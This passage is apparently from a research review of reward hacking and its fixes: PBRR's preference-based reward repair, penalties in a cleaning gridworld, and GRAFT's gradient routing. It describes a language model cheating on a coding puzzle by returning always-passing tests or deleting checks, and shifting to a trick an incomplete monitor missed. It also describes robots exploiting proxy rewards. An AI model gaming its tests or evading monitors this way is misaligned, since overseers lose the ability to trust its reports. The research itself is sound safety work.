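Here g(τ) is the discounted sum of the corrections along an attempt τ. The first penalty discourages changes where the proxy already matches the person's preference. The second discourages raising the reward of the better attempt, so that the correction lowers the reward of the worse one instead.

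| Correction to Reward B | Going straight to the shelf | Lifting forever | g² for the preferred attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 10.26 | 0 |
| Raise the delivery reward by 4 | 10.29 | 10.26 | 7.04 |
| Cut the lifting bonus by 0.3 | 7.33 | 7.18 | 0.09 |
| Charge 0.3 for dropping the block | 7.63 | 7.33 | 0 |

All three corrections make delivery the best policy, but the second penalty is much larger for raising the delivery reward than for either of the other two. Removing the lifting bonus altogether would turn Reward B back into Reward A, under which the person's choice has a probability of 99.9%.

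The researchers favour lowering rewards because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high somewhere. Raising rewards also had a side effect in the grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The reference policy watered only a few of the plants. Without the two penalties, the fitted reward was high for whatever the reference policy did, and the next policy copied that behaviour without trying the other tomatoes.

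How quickly the reward is corrected also depends on which attempts are compared. Suppose a robot has 100 options, and the proxy's only serious mistake is to rank a bad option first and the best one second. PBRR immediately compares the bad option with the reference policy's choice, lowers the bad option's reward, and finds the best option in the next round. If it picked pairs at random, it would need about 50 comparisons on average before one included the bad option.

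### Four tests

The researchers tested PBRR on the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulations and on the tomato grid, with the tomatoes rearranged to make the task harder. They simulated the person by drawing choices at random from the preference formula, using the true reward. PBRR never had access to that reward.

| Task | Attempts per round | Comparisons per round | Comparisons after two rounds | PBRR's true return after two rounds |
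|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | 38 | 361 | 722 | Above every alternative |
| Traffic | 38 | 361 | 722 | Level with learning from scratch |
| Glucose | 78 | 1,521 | 3,042 | Above every alternative |
| Pandemic | 158 | 6,241 | 12,482 | Above every alternative |

In the glucose task, each "attempt" is a third of a full episode. The paper plots returns on a scale where 0 is the return of the reference policy and 1 is that of a policy trained on the true reward. PBRR finished above 0 on all four tasks, and no alternative finished higher.

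The alternatives to PBRR included learning a whole reward from preferences, learning a correction without PBRR's penalties or its comparisons with the reference policy, and training on the uncorrected proxy with an occupancy penalty. PBRR beat the last of these even though the researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty's settings.

The tomato grid shows how the other methods went wrong. The method that started from scratch was trained on 1,800 comparisons, and in many of them the better attempt visited more tomatoes. It learned to reward every step onto a tomato's square, whereas the true reward counts only the first visit, when the robot waters the plant. The trained robot therefore stood on one tomato. Learning from preferences alone had produced the same fault as the lifting bonus in Reward B, which also rewarded a means as if it were the end.

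The method that learned a correction by comparing its own attempts had a different problem. All its attempts headed for the sprinkler, which makes every tomato look watered. The better attempts passed more tomatoes on the way, so the method raised the reward along that route and never learned about the tomatoes elsewhere. PBRR avoided this because the reference policy gave it data from other parts of the grid.

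A good reference policy isn't necessary, however. PBRR's performance hardly changed when the researchers used a reference policy with random, untrained weights, although holding the learner near such a policy would have been useless. A policy that acts at random can still show that the hack is worse than doing something else, and it may visit states the hacking policy never does.

The proxy has to contain some information about the task. When the researchers replaced the proxy for the tomato grid with a random neural network, PBRR did not come close to the best return. It worked better with proxies whose reward was too low in places. For example, PBRR repaired a proxy that penalised the robot for watering some of the tomatoes, though it needed more comparisons to do so.

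### How far to trust the repair

The simulated person makes random errors but is never deceived. In the tomato grid, the sprinkler might fool a real person who judged from the robot's camera view. PBRR would then learn nothing about the hack, or would reinforce it. Performance on the tomato grid fell even when the researchers only made random errors more frequent, so that a pair the simulated person had judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time.

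The number of judgements would also be a burden. In each round, a person might watch 158 pandemic simulations but would have to make 6,241 choices between them.

The main results average only three training runs per method. The researchers later repeated the experiments with nine runs, though for fewer rounds on three of the tasks. PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than PBRR once the comparisons had begun. But the researchers tuned the networks that learn rewards and corrections partly on attempts by a policy trained on the true reward. Practitioners don't have such a policy, so they may find the method harder to tune.

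The theory gives limited assurance. One theorem shows that if a round of repair leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. This holds because the repaired reward agrees with every comparison between the two policies, and the trained policy is the best one under that reward. The theorem assumes that the choices are error-free and that the comparisons cover everything either policy might do. If the reference policy is random, the theorem guarantees only that the trained policy is no worse than random.

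PBRR can stop short of the best policy for the same reason. Suppose the reference policy's plan is truly worth 1, and two other plans are worth 2 and 3. If the repaired reward ranks the plan worth 2 highest, the person compares it with the reference policy's plan and prefers it. Because this preference agrees with the repaired reward, PBRR makes no further correction, and the robot never tries the plan worth 3.

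Under two other theorems, the total shortfall in return over T rounds grows no faster than roughly √T. These theorems assume that returns are a linear function of known features, and they cover a version of PBRR that sometimes explores by comparing pairs of policies other than the trained policy and the reference policy. The version in the experiments always compared those two, so the theorems don't apply to it.

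A repaired reward can also fail when policies are trained on it for longer. The researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had trained policies during the repair. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually declined in the glucose task. They recommend training a new policy for no longer than policies were trained during the repair, because it may otherwise find hacks that no earlier policy reached and no person has judged.

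### Charging for known exploits

When designers know exactly how a learner exploits its reward, they can penalize that behavior. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tried this with a simulated robot on a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot should carry the dirt to the bin, one patch at a time. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, so the robot gets the same reward for covering a patch with a rug as for picking it up.

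The correction subtracts 2 from the reward each time the robot covers dirt, and another 2 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends after 40 steps. The table shows what the trained robots did in one episode.

| Training reward | Rise in the sensor's count | Dirt delivered | Dirt covered | Dirt still carried at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sensor with the extra cost | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

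The robot stopped covering dirt, but it still picked up one patch and never delivered it, which is the other exploit the penalty was meant to prevent. Discounting may be part of the reason. With γ at 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 20 steps away counts for only 0.72, less than the 1 the robot gains by picking up the dirt.

Besides adding the penalty, Osei supplied 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch for the corrected robot. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the amount of dirt delivered fell back towards the level of the uncorrected robot. The penalty seems to have turned a misaligned reward into an uninformative one. Honest cleaning now scored best, but the robot needed guidance to find it and keep doing it. The experiment used one layout and a single run of each kind, so it is only an illustration.

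In this grid, the cost measures the fault in the reward exactly. The robot can deal with a patch of dirt only by delivering it, covering it or carrying it until time runs out, so

rise in the sensor's count = dirt delivered + exploits

If the designers ended every episode after K exploits, the amount delivered could never fall more than K below the rise in the sensor's count. But this holds only because the list of exploits is complete. If the robot could also push dirt behind a cupboard, doing so with all four patches would raise the count by 4 without penalty, and the guarantee would fail without warning. Outside a grid this small, designers can seldom be sure they have listed every exploit.

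### Penalties with a blind spot

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, show what a learner does with an incomplete list. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, on a puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model returns its solution and a copy of the program that tests it, and earns full reward if the solution passes that copy. It can cheat by returning a test that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears once, or substituting an easier puzzle.

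The researchers' monitor detected only the first trick. When they penalised the attempts it flagged, the model stopped using that trick and instead deleted the check on about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. Developers who relied on this monitor might have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

The researchers' alternative, GRAFT, uses the monitor without changing the reward. It adds two sets of new neurons, called adapters, to the model and trains only those. Attempts that the monitor doesn't flag update both adapters, while flagged attempts update only the "forget" adapter, which the researchers delete after training. Flagged cheating still earns its reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to tricks that the monitor misses. Some of the training uses only the other adapter, on different programming problems that offer no chance to cheat, so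 that the model learns to work without the forget adapter.

Before the deletion, the model used the detectable trick on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before reinforcement learning. When both adapters learned from every attempt, deleting one still left a cheating rate of about 22%, so separating the flagged attempts was essential.

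The undetectable tricks never became common. The researchers suggest that once a model earns full reward from one trick, training puts little pressure on it to find another. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some of their smaller experiments the model used undetectable tricks throughout training, and deleting the adapter still removed much of the cheating. The adapter may have learned something general about cheating from the flagged examples.

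They also tried the idea without reinforcement learning by training a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When they later instructed the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30% of them. Without that instruction, models trained with most of the methods they compared cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so it is hard to tell the methods apart. The researchers also trained only one model with each method.

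GRAFT often teaches the intended task less well than a penalty does, partly because some useful skills end up in the adapter that the researchers delete. When they tested a much smaller model on six simple tasks, performance fell to almost zero on two of them if the remaining adapter wasn't trained separately. The researchers also chose settings in which penalties were known to fail, and their monitors for reinforcement learning followed simple rules. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor that works early in training may miss the cheating that appears later. They haven't tested GRAFT with a language model as the monitor.

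In the block task, a monitor could flag every attempt in which the robot drops the block. GRAFT would then confine what the robot learns from those attempts to the adapter that the designers delete. But if the robot came to lift and drop the block in every attempt, it would have no deliveries to learn from, a failure Ward and colleagues also describe. Even if it learned to deliver the block, the reward would still be Reward B, so ordinary training could later bring back the lifting cycle.
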